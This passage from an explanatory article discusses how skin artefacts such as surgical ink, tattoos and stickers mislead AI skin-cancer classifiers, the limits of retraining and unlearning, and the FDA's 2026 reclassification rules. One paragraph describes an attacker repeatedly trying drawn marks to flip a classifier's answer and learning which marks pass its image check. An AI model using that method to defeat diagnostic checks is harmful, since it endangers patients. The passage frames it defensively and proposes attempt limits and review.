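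Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that some of the seven detectors may have interfered with one another, since nobody tested them separately. The tests also differ in difficulty. Every lesion in the Heidelberg pictures had ink, so ink could not help a model tell a melanoma from a nevus, whereas a trap set misleads a model that still relies on artefacts. Unlearning one well-labelled artefact therefore seems feasible, but unlearning several entangled ones at once is unproven.

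### A mark nobody trained for

Each of these corrections covers only artefacts that someone has already identified. To correct for ink, someone has to notice that it affects the model, label it in thousands of images and retrain the model. That correction doesn't protect the model against a sticker that no one has identified. Removing an artefact from the training images can even leave a model unprepared for it. Nauta and colleagues give this as the reason coloured patches still misled their retrained classifier.

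A deliberate attacker makes the remaining weaknesses more serious. Suppose that, after retraining, a random mark has a 5% chance of changing a classifier's answer. An accidental mark would then rarely do harm, but a person using an app at home can try one mark after another. If each has an independent 5% chance, at least one of 20 marks will work about 64% of the time. They can also learn which marks pass the image check. A service could make this harder by limiting the number of attempts and having someone review cases with many attempts.

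Developers can try to make a model ignore broader differences, such as the type of camera used. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used unlearning to remove information about camera type, which they inferred from image size. This raised the AUC on a standard set of dermoscopic images from 0.853 to 0.908 with one network, but lowered it from 0.877 to 0.809 with another. Even if the method worked reliably, it would deal with differences between cameras, not with an unfamiliar mark on the skin.

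Cleaning the skin doesn't depend on such a list, because a nurse who wipes off everything removes new kinds of marks as easily as familiar ones. The table compares the remedies for different alterations. Most of its entries are inferences, because no published study seems to have compared these remedies on the same patients.

| Alteration | Cleaning and taking another picture | Automatic check | Changing the model |
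|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink beside a mole | Works if the ink comes off | Works if developers trained it to detect ink | Reduces errors |
| Tattoo across a mole | Cannot help | Can send the patient to a dermatologist | Cannot recover a hidden pattern |
| Chest drain | Cannot help | Can flag the drain, but the patient still needs a reading | May reduce reliance on the drain |
| Faint film on the lens | Works once someone notices it | Probably misses it if the picture is sharp and bright | Helps only if training included similar films |
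| New mark drawn on purpose | Works if staff remove every mark | Probably misses it | Offers little protection |

### What the FDA now requires

In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reclassified software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer to assess lesions. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moves these products from class III, which requires full approval, to class II. A company can now usually sell such a product after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the product must also meet a set of special requirements.

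Companies must test their devices on patients who represent the intended users in age, body site, skin type and other relevant clinical factors. The label must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm and name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected or has not been validated. Sensitivity must exceed 90% for lesions that are likely to spread, unless the company can justify another figure. Companies must also collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient.

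The listed factors do not include ink, rulers or dressings, and an overall sensitivity figure could hide a failure on marked skin. In a test with 100 melanomas, five of them beside ink, a device could miss all five and still reach 91% sensitivity by finding 91 of the other 95. Reporting sensitivity separately for marked skin would show this failure, but five cases would be too few for a precise estimate.

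The order requires data from the conditions in which people are expected to use the device. If clinics routinely mark moles before photographing them, a regulator could reasonably ask for tests on marked skin. But a company whose instructions forbid ink could reply that inked skin isn't an expected condition. An instruction against ink can therefore protect patients while also sparing the company a test. A regulator could close this gap by asking for tests of foreseeable misuse. FotoFinder's own manual already lists pictures with visible tattoos in that category.

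When the FDA consulted a panel of advisers in 2022, most thought there was not enough information to write suitable requirements, and various members opposed moving the devices to a less strictly regulated class. Some also warned that implants could interfere with the devices. The FDA answered that published research, earlier approvals and its databases of incidents and recalls were sufficient, partly because these devices only support a doctor's decision. It added several of the testing and labelling requirements in response to the panel.

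The rules also affect how quickly a company can correct a fault. If it retrains a model to ignore ink and the change is significant enough to need a new submission, the FDA reviews the new version before sale. This delays the correction, but it lets the agency check that the new model hasn't become worse on clean skin, as Nauta's retrained model did at its original threshold.

Incident reports could reveal artefacts that nobody thought to test for. In its 2025 instructions, Skin Analytics told British users that they could report harm through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and users in the European Union that they could report it to their national authority. A report is useful only if the clinic has kept the original picture, the program's answer and its version number, because without them nobody can repeat the analysis with the ink removed.

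A missed melanoma may be discovered only months later, after the ink has washed off. False alarms are easier to spot, but if a dermatologist reassures the patient the same day, there is no harm to report. The Heidelberg doctors noticed the effect of ink through such false alarms. Clinics could collect them without waiting for an injury by adding a checkbox to the patient's record for any wrong AI answer on a picture that contains something other than skin.
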